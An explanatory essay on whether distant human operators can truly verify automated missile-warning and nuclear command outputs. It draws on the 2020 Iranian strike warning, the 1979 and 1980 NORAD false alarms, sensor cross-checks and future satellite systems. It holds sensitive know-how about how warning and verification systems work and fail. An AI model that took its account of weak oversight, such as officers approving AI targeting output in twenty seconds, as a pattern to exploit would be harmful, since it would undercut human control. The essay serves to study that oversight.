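# Can remote human operators verify automated military decisions in nuclear and space-defence command?

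## What a distant operator can and cannot see

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, computers, links, people and procedures that a state uses to get warning of a nuclear attack and send orders to its nuclear forces. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), NC3 in the United States supports the president's authority to order nuclear use and, by some estimates, consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in orbit. Space defence means protecting satellites from attack, and monitoring launches and orbiting objects to do so. The two fields overlap because the satellites that warn of missiles are also targets.

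People in nuclear and space-defence command judge events thousands of kilometres away that they know about only through machines. An operator is a person on duty who receives machine output and must pass it on, act on it or reject it. Presidents and senior commanders decide later, using what operators have passed on.

On the night of 7 January 2020, infrared sensors on satellites detected the heat of rocket engines over Iran. Operators of the 2nd Space Warning Squadron at Buckley Air Force Base in Colorado saw a large number of missiles appear in quick succession, heading for bases in Iraq that housed American troops. The missiles flew for about six minutes. The mission commander, Lieutenant Mariano Long, telephoned the warning to two command centres, and the squadron finished its part within half the time the rules allow. Troops at the bases took cover and nobody died, but the crew did not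 know that yet. *How the Space Force foiled an Iranian missile attack* (Air Force Times, 2021) recounts that they followed the strike on television news and Twitter, and that at least one of them went home without learning how it had ended.

Nobody at Buckley could see the sky over Iraq directly. The squadron's commander, Brandon Davenport, described the satellite system as a passive collector: "All it really does is collect IR photons." The crew inferred everything they knew about the missiles, including that they were missiles, from infrared light.

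### Event, signal, interpretation, display

An officer's decision depends on four things that are easy to confuse: the event, the signal it leaves in a sensor, the software's interpretation of that signal, and the display on which the officer reads the result. Any of them can mislead the officer even when nothing is wrong with the others.

A detected event may be real but harmless. Rocket engines give off heat whether they carry a warhead or a weather satellite, and most of the missiles that the Buckley squadron reports (about 1,000 in 2020) do not threaten Americans. The Defense Support Program, an older family of US warning satellites, also detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions. Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reports that the last two satellites in the program left service in September 2026.

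The signal can be missing or late. In 2008, a component failure sent the newest Defense Support Program satellite drifting off its orbit a year after launch. An enemy can also cause such a loss deliberately. Task & Purpose's *Iran war demonstrates a ‘combat credible’ Space Force, top guardian says* covers a speech in which General Chance Saltzman, the head of the US Space Force, listed jammers, as well as microwave and laser weapons that can damage satellites. Ground radars are vulnerable too. *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to ‘evolve’* (Novelly, 2026) reports that several important ones were hit during the 2026 war with Iran. A quiet screen can therefore mean either that nobody has launched anything or that the sensor has stopped working, and an operator needs some way to tell which.

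Interpretation begins when software separates threats from other signals. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes warning systems that raise an alert automatically once the processed data cross a preset threshold, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic trajectory. If the threshold is badly chosen, the software can produce a wrong report from accurate data. Software can also work as designed on data that did not come from a sensor. In November 1979, a test scenario entered the live computer at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the headquarters that assesses missile warnings, and produced a false indication of attack. A White House fact sheet circulated by the national security adviser, Brzezinski (1980), describes the incident.

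On 3 June 1980 the fault was further along, in the link to the display. A screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two incoming missiles and soon afterwards 200. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the cause to President Carter in a memorandum, *False Missile Alert* (1980). A minicomputer formatted NORAD's warning data for transmission and sent them to the other command centres. With no attack under way, it should have sent a string of zeros, but it had begun to insert 2s at random. NORAD's own screen received its information by another route and never showed a missile.

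The duty officers could notice this because the boards that displayed the computer's count also displayed indications from the radars and satellites, and there were none. Brown wrote that comparing the count with the sensor indications was enough for the officers to recognise from the beginning that they were probably looking at a false alarm.

### Three questions for the operator

An operator who receives a report of an attack can ask whether the data are sound, whether the interpretation follows from the data, and whether the recommended action is right. A good answer to one question does not settle the others.

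Whether the data are sound depends largely on equipment. An operator needs to know whether the sensor is working, whether other sensors agree, and whether the numbers arrived unaltered, and can learn much of this from status indicators and telephone calls. After the June 1980 alarm, the command centres kept a secure voice line open among themselves so that people at one centre could overrule a false computer indication at another.

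Whether an operator can verify an automated interpretation depends a good deal on the kind of software. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) compares a flight-planning program with an AI targeting system. The flight planner computes a route from fixed inputs such as fuel, weight and weather. Its logic is open and its outputs are reproducible, so a reviewer can confirm that it calculated correctly. Users of the targeting system have a much less defined task. They must supervise probabilistic recommendations and notice when the system is operating outside the conditions it was meant for. Missile warning involves both kinds of task. Anyone with the tracking data can recompute a trajectory, but no calculation on those data establishes that a launch is an attack. Agahi (2026) points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that this judgement requires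 political and military context that AI systems may lack.

The accuracy of the data does not settle whether an action is right. On 3 June, Strategic Air Command had its crews moving to their aircraft and starting engines less than two minutes after the false display appeared. Brown noted that it took such steps even when it knew the data were ambiguous, to make sure the bombers would survive if the attack were real. That may have been a reasonable precaution, even though the information was worthless. The opposite case, in which a true and correctly interpreted warning comes with a disastrous recommendation, is more worrying, because an officer who has confirmed that missiles are in flight has not yet checked anything about how to respond.

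Software increasingly helps both to interpret information and to recommend action. A decision-support system sorts information, assesses a situation or recommends an action, and leaves the formal decision to a person. Saltini and colleagues describe American versions that calculate trajectories, impact points and time to target for each incoming weapon, compare the tracks with intelligence databases and set out options for commanders. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) notes that nuclear operations have used this general kind of automation for decades. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, worries about AI further upstream, in intelligence and surveillance systems that are not formally nuclear. He warns that decision-makers may not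 know that AI has shaped the picture in front of them. An operator who does not know this cannot question the AI's interpretation, because it looks like data.

### Approving and verifying

Verification means testing a machine's report or recommendation against evidence that could show it to be wrong, in time to change the outcome. Approval means letting the output through. The two can look identical to an observer because both end with a person saying yes, but only verification could stop a machine's error from being acted on.

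The evidence must also be independent, meaning that it would not be wrong for the same reason as the output being checked. A second opinion does not always meet this standard. When Iran fired some 120 ballistic missiles at Israel in April 2024, along with cruise missiles and drones, American warning crews worked in pairs. One operator checked a missile's trajectory and another experienced operator confirmed it, a procedure that a senior enlisted leader described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning* as two-person verification. A second operator can catch a misread screen or a missed track, but both operators are looking at the same data. If a satellite or its software had been at fault, they would have agreed on the same mistake. Dual phenomenology, the practice of confirming a warning with sensors that detect different physical effects, is meant to catch such errors.

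Some human checks can catch very few errors. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites accounts of officers in a current conflict who approved an AI targeting system's output in as little as twenty seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic, without examining or understanding how the system had classified the person. This check was weak because what the officers looked at could expose only one narrow kind of error. Twenty seconds can be enough for some checks. In missile warning, which is a different task from targeting people, the officers of 1980 could see almost at once that the sensor indications were missing.

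Official policy usually describes the human role by where it falls in the decision sequence. A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a human on the loop can stop a machine that otherwise acts on its own. The encyclopaedia article *Nuclear command and control* reports that in February 2026 a senior US defence official reaffirmed that a human would stay in the loop on nuclear weapons. That commitment rules out an automatic launch, but leaves open whether the person will have any means of checking what they are asked to approve.

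Meaningful human control is a more demanding standard. People must have enough understanding of a system, enough time and enough power over it to decide its effects and be answerable for them. Theorists disagree about what satisfies this standard, but they share a worry that a poor design can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to prevent it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) raises this worry about oversight in general.

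### What distance removes and what it adds

The engineer Ken Goldberg coined the word "telepistemology" in 1996 for the study of how distance affects belief and knowledge. Goldberg writes in *Telerobotics and Telepistemology Bibliography* that viewing technologies raise the question of what is real and what is an artefact of the viewing process. The random 2s of 1980 were such an artefact.

A distant operator's most obvious loss is direct perception. *Drones, information technology, and distance* (Coeckelbergh, 2013) contrasts hand-to-hand fighters, who get immediate feedback through every sense, with drone pilots, who see their targets on a screen and may not fully know what their actions do to people on the ground. Coeckelbergh considers this a moral problem too, because Aristotle made knowing what one is doing a condition of responsibility. He also finds that surveillance partly makes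 up for the loss, because crews who watch a place for long enough start to imagine the lives of the people in it. Missile-warning operators cannot make up for it this way, because the heat signal lasts only while the engines burn and they cannot ask for a second look at the same launch.

Remote operators also lack local witnesses, but this matters less than one might expect. Someone at the target without a satellite feed knows less about an approaching missile than a crew on another continent. At Al Asad air base in Iraq, members of a security patrol heard the alarm over the radio, ran for their vehicle and saw the first missile strike 100 metres away. Their account would have settled any doubt in Colorado, but it would have come a few minutes too late to help. Machines are the only timely source of information about this kind of event, so the practical question is whether the operator has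 more than one of them.

A distant operator can often verify an automated decision by calling people who are reading other instruments. The unit responsible for US missile warning combines satellites with ground radars, and some of its crews work in Greenland and the United Kingdom. During the 1979 alarm, staff at the warning centre contacted American radar sites and learned that the radars showed no attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that people were sceptical from the start because relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm that autumn.

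Political context can also make operators more ready to believe a warning. The Buckley crew had been expecting Iranian retaliation since an American drone strike killed General Qassem Soleimani four days earlier, and Long recalled knowing immediately that this was the threat they had been waiting for. The crew was right, but they would have been just as ready to believe a false track that night.

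Distance also keeps operators out of physical danger, which ought to help them think, but they still have to work quickly. An officer who passed on warnings in April 2024 remembered "sheer chaos", and *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026), an official account, describes timelines on the operations floor shrinking from minutes to seconds when the first alert arrives.

### A test for a human check

A remote operator's check is verification rather than a formality only if four conditions hold. The operator needs independent evidence and enough understanding of the system and the situation to interpret it, including what a blank indicator means. The operator also needs time to check the decision against that evidence before the outcome is fixed, and the authority to refuse, so that a "no" or an "I doubt it" changes what happens next.

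These conditions are close to those that Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues set out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). They hold that an effective overseer has causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Independent evidence and understanding are two parts of this knowledge, and authority to refuse is a form of causal power. They require only enough knowledge to achieve the purpose of the oversight, not perfect knowledge. They exclude what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. Self-control and good intentions are easier to presume in trained officers, though Sterz and colleagues point out that a job dull enough to make attention wander also undermines self-control.

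How fully each condition must be met depends on the consequences of a mistake. The crew at Buckley in 2020 had some evidence that did not come from their satellites, because an intelligence report had predicted an attack within a three-hour window that night and the bases had already moved some people out. That evidence supported the general expectation of an attack but did not confirm any particular track. It was more than enough for a warning to take cover, since a false alarm would have meant only that some soldiers spent part of the night in a bunker, but it would be far too weak to support a nuclear response.

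## How a missile warning is produced and checked

The Buckley crew's warning in January 2020 was a theatre warning, which goes to forces in one region so that they can protect themselves. Strategic warning is for national leaders who might have to decide on nuclear use, and mainly concerns a missile attack on North America. The United States uses the same satellites for both but tolerates more mistakes in theatre warnings than in strategic ones.

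Much of what outsiders know about the procedures comes from Strategic Instruction 534-16. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, issued the 111-page document in September 2011 and released a redacted version in 2018. Hayes (2026) examines it in detail in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* ("NUDET" is short for nuclear detonation). Hayes acknowledges that later orders may have superseded the instruction but considers its main design still relevant. A directive from the U.S. Space Force (2022) still placed the warning units within the same system for warning and attack assessment, so at least the framework had lasted eleven years.

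According to the instruction, theatre commanders follow a strategy of "assured" warning, accepting "the increased likelihood of false event reports" in order to get the fastest possible report. A theatre message estimates when a missile will land and which area is at risk, and the sender refines the estimate as more data arrive. Strategic warning has "little room for error", and the instruction requires it to be unambiguous.

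The control station at Buckley releases theatre data over one network and strategic data over another, so a person or a machine has to sort each launch into the right category. Under the instruction, putting a launch in the wrong category counts as a reporting error in its own right, because the category "prompts certain actions at the operational and strategic levels". Hayes also worries that a fault in the shared satellites or ground station could corrupt both kinds of warning at the same time.

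### Detection, discrimination and notification

The instruction divides warning into three tasks. Detection means distinguishing an event, such as a missile launch or a nuclear explosion, from known satellites and from noise, including the aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination means analysing the event's location, direction and other characteristics to decide whether it threatens American interests. Notification means sending the results to command centres, by computer link or by voice, with enough detail about who, what, when and where for someone to make a decision.

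Each task involves a trade-off between doing it well and avoiding anomalous reports. Commanders can adjust the balance, but in the drafters' words "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". A detector set to catch every faint launch will also report some glare, but setting it to ignore glare may make it miss a launch. Three decades earlier, two US senators who investigated the false alarms of 1980 had described keeping the satellites sensitive without flooding the system with irrelevant detections as a continuing problem (Hart and Goldwater, 1980, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*).

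This is hard to reconcile with the demand for unambiguous warning. Hayes is struck by how often the word "unambiguous" appears in the instruction. He thinks a system designed around unambiguous information is likely to mislead its users, since real information is usually degraded. A more charitable reading is that ambiguous reports may enter the system as long as nobody passes them to the president as certain. The system would then depend on the checks made before a report reaches the president.

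### From the satellite to the first operator

Nobody on the ground sees everything a warning satellite's sensor picks up. The retired Defense Support Program satellites, for example, discarded most of their data in orbit. *A Route to Armageddon* (Postol, 2022) reports that more than 6,000 detectors produced up to 34 million brightness readings a second. Electronics on the satellite discarded the weaker readings, then discarded more, and sent about 22,000 a second to the ground, or roughly one in 1,500.

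Computers at the ground station then compared successive readings to remove the background, which is largely sunlight reflected from cloud tops. Many false signals remained after this step. The software next looked for detections whose positions and times fit a moving missile, and compared the resulting track with the brightness and movement of known missiles. It then estimated the missile's type, launch point, launch time and heading. By the time an operator received this estimate, the software had already made several judgements about which data mattered.

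Operators at Buckley are still closer to the sensors than anyone later in the warning process. They now use the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). *How the Space Force foiled an Iranian missile attack* reports that they can point some of its sensors at a region of concern and see what class of missile is flying and where it is heading. In 2011 theatre forces also had small Army ground stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan, which received data straight from the satellites and processed them locally. Their crews did not have to wait for word from Colorado, though they depended on the same satellites.

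Peacetime rules require a two-action release for theatre reports, meaning that one operator must take two separate steps to send the message from the station, such as pressing the release button twice. This guards against accidental release, but it doesn't catch a misread track because the same operator performs both steps. In a crisis or a war, the site commander may reduce the requirement to a single action. Hayes attributes this to the short flight times of theatre missiles. That is a fair reason, but it means an accidental report is most likely to be sent when its recipients are most inclined to believe it.

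The instruction also lists the mistakes that operators at these stations can make. A false report describes an event that did not happen or did not qualify. A double release gives one missile two track numbers, so it looks like two. Failing to report a real missile counts as a "mission failure". The station must correct a false report with a cancellation message and a voice announcement. If a system fault is producing the errors, the station must stop them, by disabling its own outgoing links if necessary. These rules encourage an operator in doubt to report, which is probably the right incentive for theatre warning, because a mistaken report can be withdrawn within moments and a missed missile may cost lives.

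### Confirmation by a second kind of sensor

The main technical safeguard for strategic warning is dual phenomenology, the use of two kinds of sensor that detect different physical signs of a missile. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines during its boost phase, the first few minutes of flight. Radars detect the missile or its warhead by bouncing radio waves off it. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket flame to an infrared sensor, but radar will not detect a warhead there. A dead rocket stage falling out of orbit may look like a warhead on radar, but no satellite will have detected its launch that day.

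Satellite evidence arrives before radar evidence. Hart and Goldwater set out the expected sequence in a Soviet attack. Satellites would detect the launches almost at once. Radars on the American coasts would pick up submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain would pick up land-based missiles several minutes after that. Another radar, in North Dakota, would track the land-based missiles near the end of their roughly 30-minute flight.

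According to *Defensive Watch* (1985), an article by an Air Force officer in Air & Space Forces Magazine, no significant action at the time followed a satellite warning until another source had confirmed it, except where there was "early, substantial single-source evidence". The article doesn't define "substantial". The exception is understandable, since a large attack might destroy the radars before they could confirm it. But it means the rule offers the least protection against false warnings of a mass attack, like the one in November 1979, when a test scenario entered NORAD's computer.

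Theatre warning uses a different cross-check called stereo coverage, in which two satellites watch the same area from different angles. An area gets the top rating, green, only if satellites cover all of it in stereo. Combining the two views locates a missile in three dimensions and helps to identify it. It can also expose a failing sensor, or a glint that is bright from only one direction. A stereo detection is still weaker evidence than a radar track, because both satellites detect infrared light and the same ground software may process their data. A flaw in that software would be a common-cause failure, a single fault that misleads several sensors, displays or people at once.

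An operator also has to know whether the second sensor could have seen the launch. For strategic warning, the instruction rates the infrared and radar systems separately. Green means that a system covers at least 75 per cent of the area from which a threat might come, yellow means 25 to 74.9 per cent, and red means less. Even a system rated green may leave up to a quarter of that area uncovered. If the radars don't detect a reported launch inside their coverage, the warning is probably false, but if the launch was reported in a gap, the lack of a radar detection isn't evidence either way.

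Fault-reporting rules help operators tell the two apart. When a theatre station's ability to do its job changes for more than two minutes, the station must immediately tell the Missile Warning Center, which coordinates the stations' reports. It must say what has failed and when it expects to recover. Stations rate themselves by the worst of their sensor, processor and communications, so a working satellite with a broken link counts as broken, as it would seem to the officer at the far end.

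Orbiting sensors that detect nuclear explosions provide a third kind of evidence, independent of rocket flames and radar echoes. The instruction requires a separate assessment of every detonation, even if commanders have already concluded that an attack is under way. These sensors can confirm whether someone has used a nuclear weapon, but they cannot help a leader who has to decide before the first warhead lands.

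### From the warning centre to the president

Voice calls run alongside the computer messages. When a theatre station detects a launch, it opens a conference called First Detect First Report, announces one or more launches and their country of origin, and names the areas at risk if the local plan requires it. The station or the Missile Warning Center then polls the participants one by one. If somebody does not answer, the caller says "Nothing Heard" and moves on. According to the instruction, callers should expect silence from some users during real events, because those users will be busy.

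The poll establishes who has received the warning. When five commands acknowledge the same message, they add no evidence that it is true. The staff of the Missile Warning Center must decide whether the data are real or false. They use all the information they have, give users a worst case, point out anything they know to be wrong, and finish with a summary and another poll.

If the missile might be heading for North America, NORAD's commander is responsible for the assessment. Staff match up the reports from different sensors and make a recommendation. In the 1985 account, the officer in charge of NORAD's command centre also contacted sensor sites around the world at once, and the operator of a coastal radar said how confident he or she was in its report. The operator could add information that the computer message lacked, such as that the radar had been malfunctioning all week.

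Other regional commanders report on attacks in their own areas, and Strategic Command makes the assessment if one of them cannot. Hayes sees this arrangement as a way to correct a theatre command's mistake, but he also warns that a centralised global system could now spread an error in seconds, whereas the loosely connected regional commands of the 1980s might have kept it local.

According to Hart and Goldwater, four command posts received missile warning data in 1980: NORAD, Strategic Air Command, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and its alternate in Maryland. All four received data directly from the infrared satellites and the newer coastal radars, known as Pave Paws. They also received NORAD's analysis of a submarine missile attack, so their duty officers had two separate calculations to compare. Data from every other sensor went only to NORAD, which sent out its results.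 An officer in the Pentagon could therefore check a report of land-based missiles against the satellite data, but had to rely on NORAD for what the northern radars showed. The display of direct data exposed the false counts of June 1980, though even that data had passed through computers at the sensor sites and ground stations.

The four posts discussed doubtful data in conference calls at three levels. Duty officers held a Missile Display Conference to evaluate a detection, and it ended when NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat. If a threat seemed possible, a Threat Assessment Conference brought in more senior officials, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could order first steps to protect the forces. The president took part only at the third level, the Missile Attack Conference. Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences as follows.

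| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile Display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat Assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile Attack | 0 | 0 |

Routine conferences averaged about four a day in 1979 and twelve a day in the following six months. All of them resulted from real sensor detections or from changes in the sensors' position or settings. Duty officers therefore had plenty of practice dismissing harmless events, and they raised very few to the next level.

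Two of the four Threat Assessment Conferences concerned real objects. In October 1979, a rocket body about to fall out of orbit registered as a missile launch on a radar in Oregon. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the predicted impact area of one looked unusual. The November 1979 test scenario and the faulty chip of June 1980 caused the other two conferences.

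Computer and communications faults accounted for half of the serious cases even though they were rare. NORAD kept no record of them before June 1980, but its spokesmen estimated two or three a year, compared with thousands of sensor detections. One likely reason these faults caused so many serious cases is that crews routinely saw glare, satellites and test launches and could recognise them. Faulty equipment could display an attack of any size, and nobody had practised dealing with such faults.

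By the time a president joins the call, other people have already interpreted the sensor data. The instruction refers to earlier events "assessed as YES", which suggests how little of the original signal may be left. A president can ask whether radar has confirmed what the satellites detected and how confident NORAD is, but has no practical way to examine a track. Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the people who decide whether the country is under attack separate from those who manage the response, because the two jobs call for different judgements under extreme pressure. They noted that hardly anyone had formally studied the question, although nobody they asked disagreed with the separation. It also means that the officers in charge of the bombers and missiles do not assess the evidence for using them.

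### The sensors in 2026

Traffic through this system has grown since the conferences of 1980. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles for an uneventful shift at Buckley, while hundreds may fly in a day during a war such as the current one with Iran. No public count shows how many detections crews now dismiss.

Now that the Defense Support Program is gone, SBIRS is the main source of infrared warning. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's procurement arm, describes it as six primary satellites in geosynchronous orbit, where each stays above the same region, and several sensors in highly elliptical orbits. Its replacement, Next-Gen OPIR, is late. Breaking Defense's *First Next-Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025) reported that the new system would have only four satellites, two geosynchronous and two polar, and that the first would launch no earlier than March 2026. In October 2026,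 Albon described the Space Force as still preparing to field its next generation of warning satellites.

A December 2025 entry in the U.S. Space Force's *Combat Forces Command* records that the command accepted the Long Range Discrimination Radar for operations. Heat and radar echoes remain physically independent signals, but one unit, Mission Delta 4, operates both heat sensors and radars, so a mistake in its training or procedures could affect how crews handle both.

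The Space Development Agency plans to have at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit to track missiles and relay data. The Government Accountability Office's audit *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) explains that the older satellites are few and easy to locate, which makes them attractive targets. Losing one of several hundred would matter less. Satellites in low orbit may also track hypersonic missiles better, although each can watch a given patch of ground for only about ten minutes. The auditors doubt the schedule because the Space Development Agency has overestimated how ready some of the technology is.

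These satellites will do much more of the interpretation in orbit. An onboard processor is meant to pick out possible missiles in the raw infrared images, build tracks that record their position, motion and brightness, and convert each track into a standard message for the ground. The older Defense Support Program satellites already filtered data in orbit, but they sent individual readings to ground computers, which built the tracks. An operator who doubts a track from low orbit may have no image to check. Views from several satellites could make up for some of this loss, unless the satellites all run the same flawed software.

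### Russia and China

Russia also has infrared satellites and large ground radars, but Postol argues that the satellites are too limited to serve as a proper second source. American satellites look down and pick out a rocket flame against sunlit cloud, which requires very many small detectors. He says Russian satellites instead watch the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile stands out against black space. From the right position, they can cover the missile fields of the northern United States this way, but not all the oceans from which submarines might fire.

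Russia's first warning of a submarine attack would come from radar. Postol estimates that it would give Russian leaders seven or eight minutes, a quarter to a third of the time American leaders would have. The radars use low frequencies because warheads reflect them strongly, but a high-altitude nuclear explosion can blind radars at these frequencies for tens of minutes.

American crews can treat a lack of infrared detections as strong evidence that nobody has launched anything. If Postol is right that Russia's satellites do not watch the relevant ocean, a Russian officer cannot use them to dismiss a false radar track, because they would show nothing whether or not there had been a launch. Postol also contends that these shortfalls have forced Russia into a posture in which its forces would launch automatically under certain conditions.

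Russian specialists dispute the diagnosis. Postol's slides reproduce a reply by Alexei Arbatov and two retired generals, Vladimir Dvorkin and Viktor Yesin, who wrote that a new satellite constellation was due for completion by 2020 and that Russia could detect an attack in time. Postol lists four satellites of the new type, called Tundra, launched between 2015 and 2020. He infers from their elongated orbits that they still watch the Earth's edge. This inference is uncertain because the United States also puts warning sensors in highly elliptical orbits, and an orbit alone does not show where a sensor is pointing. His point about the number of satellites is stronger, because the previous Russian system needed nine in such orbits for round-the-clock coverage, though a more capable design might need fewer.

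Much less is public about China. Saltini and colleagues describe its nuclear command system as far simpler than the American or Russian one and free of Cold War equipment, which they say lets China adopt new technology quickly. A newer system may avoid the ageing hardware that produced the American false alarm of June 1980, but crews will have had less time to learn how it fails. It is hard to judge from public information whether Chinese satellites and radars watch the same launch areas, and so whether an officer could use one to check the other.

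## What operators checked during nuclear false alarms

Records of the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, many of them originally secret, show almost minute by minute what duty officers had on their displays, whom they called and what their forces were doing. Soviet and Russian incidents are harder to reconstruct.

### 3 June 1980

At about 2.26 a.m. in Washington, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later the number rose, and it soon reached 200. Nobody yet knew that a faulty chip in NORAD's minicomputer was inserting 2s into the missile count. According to Hart and Goldwater, SAC officers telephoned NORAD, which had no indication of any launch. SAC's duty controller still sent the alert crews to their bombers and tankers with orders to start the engines.

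The display then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard. A few minutes later it showed missiles again, this time land-based ones. The times below come from Secretary of Defense Harold Brown's 7 June memorandum to President Carter and from a NORAD talking paper, Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980).

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
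| 2 | SAC orders crews to their aircraft |
| 3 | NORAD reports all clear |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon opens a Missile Display Conference |
| 15 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 24 | The Pentagon moves up to a Threat Assessment Conference |
| 26 | Pacific Command starts to launch its airborne command post |
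| 29 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Soon after the first conference opened, the Pentagon's display changed to show 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly landed already. Neither NORAD nor the alternate command post in Maryland displayed any false missiles that night.

In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that the officers concerned recognised the false indication within two or three minutes. Yet the Pentagon's duty officer called in more senior people at minute 24, nine minutes after NORAD had assessed the information as false. Hart and Goldwater explain that this was meant to end the incident and ensure everyone knew there was no threat. The call also set off further precautions. Pacific Command's aircraft for directing forces if its headquarters is destroyed took off after NORAD's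 commander had confirmed that there was no threat. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a briefing book by the National Security Archive, a research institute, adds that this aircraft stayed up for several hours and that the president's own command plane taxied into position near Washington but did not take off.

### Three reasons for disbelief

Air Force personnel later gave Hart and Goldwater's investigation three reasons for rejecting the warning. No sensor had detected a missile. The numbers didn't follow any sequence a real attack would produce, and the command posts were receiving very different indications.

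The missing detections were the best evidence, because SAC and the Pentagon received data directly from the satellites and coastal radars, and the faulty computer could not affect it. Those satellites and radars should also have been the first to detect submarine-launched missiles. The check was a little weaker for the 2,020 land-based missiles, because the display attributed them to the northern radars, whose data only NORAD received.

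The strange numbers also gave the officers reason to doubt the warning. *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, by Geoffrey Forden of MIT, describes a count that went from two missiles to none and then to 200. No sensible attacker would launch missiles in that pattern, and a report that 220 missiles have already landed is not credible if nothing has exploded. But this reasoning depends on what the officer thinks an enemy would do, and on luck, because a different fault might have produced a steady, believable number.

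The command posts' displays disagreed, so at least one had to be wrong, but officers could not tell which from the disagreement alone. A real attack could have been under way even if the Pentagon's display was broken. The disagreement was useful mainly because every false count had come over the circuits from NORAD, which gave the officers a good idea of where to look for the fault.

### The second alarm and the repairs

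The component had already failed once, on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles and the alternate command post's display showed 9,000. Both displays cleared within seconds, nobody took any alert action, and NORAD began a technical investigation. After 3 June, NORAD installed software to catch a repeat and returned its computers to that night's configuration to try to reproduce the error. The error returned on the afternoon of 6 June, and the new software failed to stop it.

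This time SAC's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles, the Pentagon's showed six and the alternate post's showed 2,020. SAC's crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines again. NORAD immediately reported no confidence in the displays. The Pentagon closed its conference four minutes after the first false number, but SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert, even though everyone involved already knew that this computer could produce false missile warnings. The White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, records that officers did not convene a Threat Assessment Conference, although a later audit lists one.

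Brown told Carter that SAC behaved this way because it now kept its bombers on the ground. In the 1950s and 1960s, SAC had kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times, where a surprise attack could not destroy them. Better warning had made that unnecessary, but crews on the ground now had to react to any indication of missiles, however unlikely it might look afterwards. Under this rule, an officer who doubted a warning could shorten the alert but not prevent it.

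Several of the repairs gave people something new to check. NORAD's officers had been unable to see what their computer was sending to the other command posts, so engineers installed a display of outgoing messages and an alarm that sounded whenever a missile warning went out. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) adds that NORAD's commander now had to release every outgoing warning. NORAD also stopped testing its links with blank attack messages. These had the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, so a single corrupted digit looked like a launch. The new test message reported only the condition of the link. Other software traced each message from input to transmission to check that it had not changed.

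The most important change for verification was to the instructions for SAC's duty officer, who had previously been under orders to alert the bomber and tanker force on any indication of attack. Under most conditions, the officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the data coming directly from the sensors before alerting the force. Budura's paper describes a stricter version, in which SAC would hold its forces back until NORAD expressed medium or high confidence in the warning or the direct sensor data supported it. Officers already had the means to check on 3 June, but under the new instructions the result could affect whether the crews moved.

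The engineers may not have found the whole cause. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected 46-cent chip fail again in tests. Brown also warned that an unrelated malfunction might one day cause another false alert.

### 9 November 1979

Seven months earlier, the officers had faced a false attack that looked real because simulated data from a NORAD computer test had entered the live system. Press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive considers that a distortion, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that investigators had been unable to reproduce the failure and that he did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Before the alarm, NORAD officials had recognised the danger of testing on the live computer and asked for a separate one, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm,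 $16 million was spent on a separate test facility.

According to the National Security Archive, the warning screens showed 1,400 missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes just the kind of attack that officers had practised for, aimed at command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The same attack appeared at NORAD, SAC and both Pentagon command posts, so it did not look like a local glitch.

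Two tests that helped officers reject the warning of June 1980 were whether the attack pattern was plausible and whether the command posts agreed. In November 1979, either test would have made an officer more confident that the attack was real. The pattern was plausible because people had designed it to be, and the command posts agreed because NORAD's computer was sending them all the same simulation.

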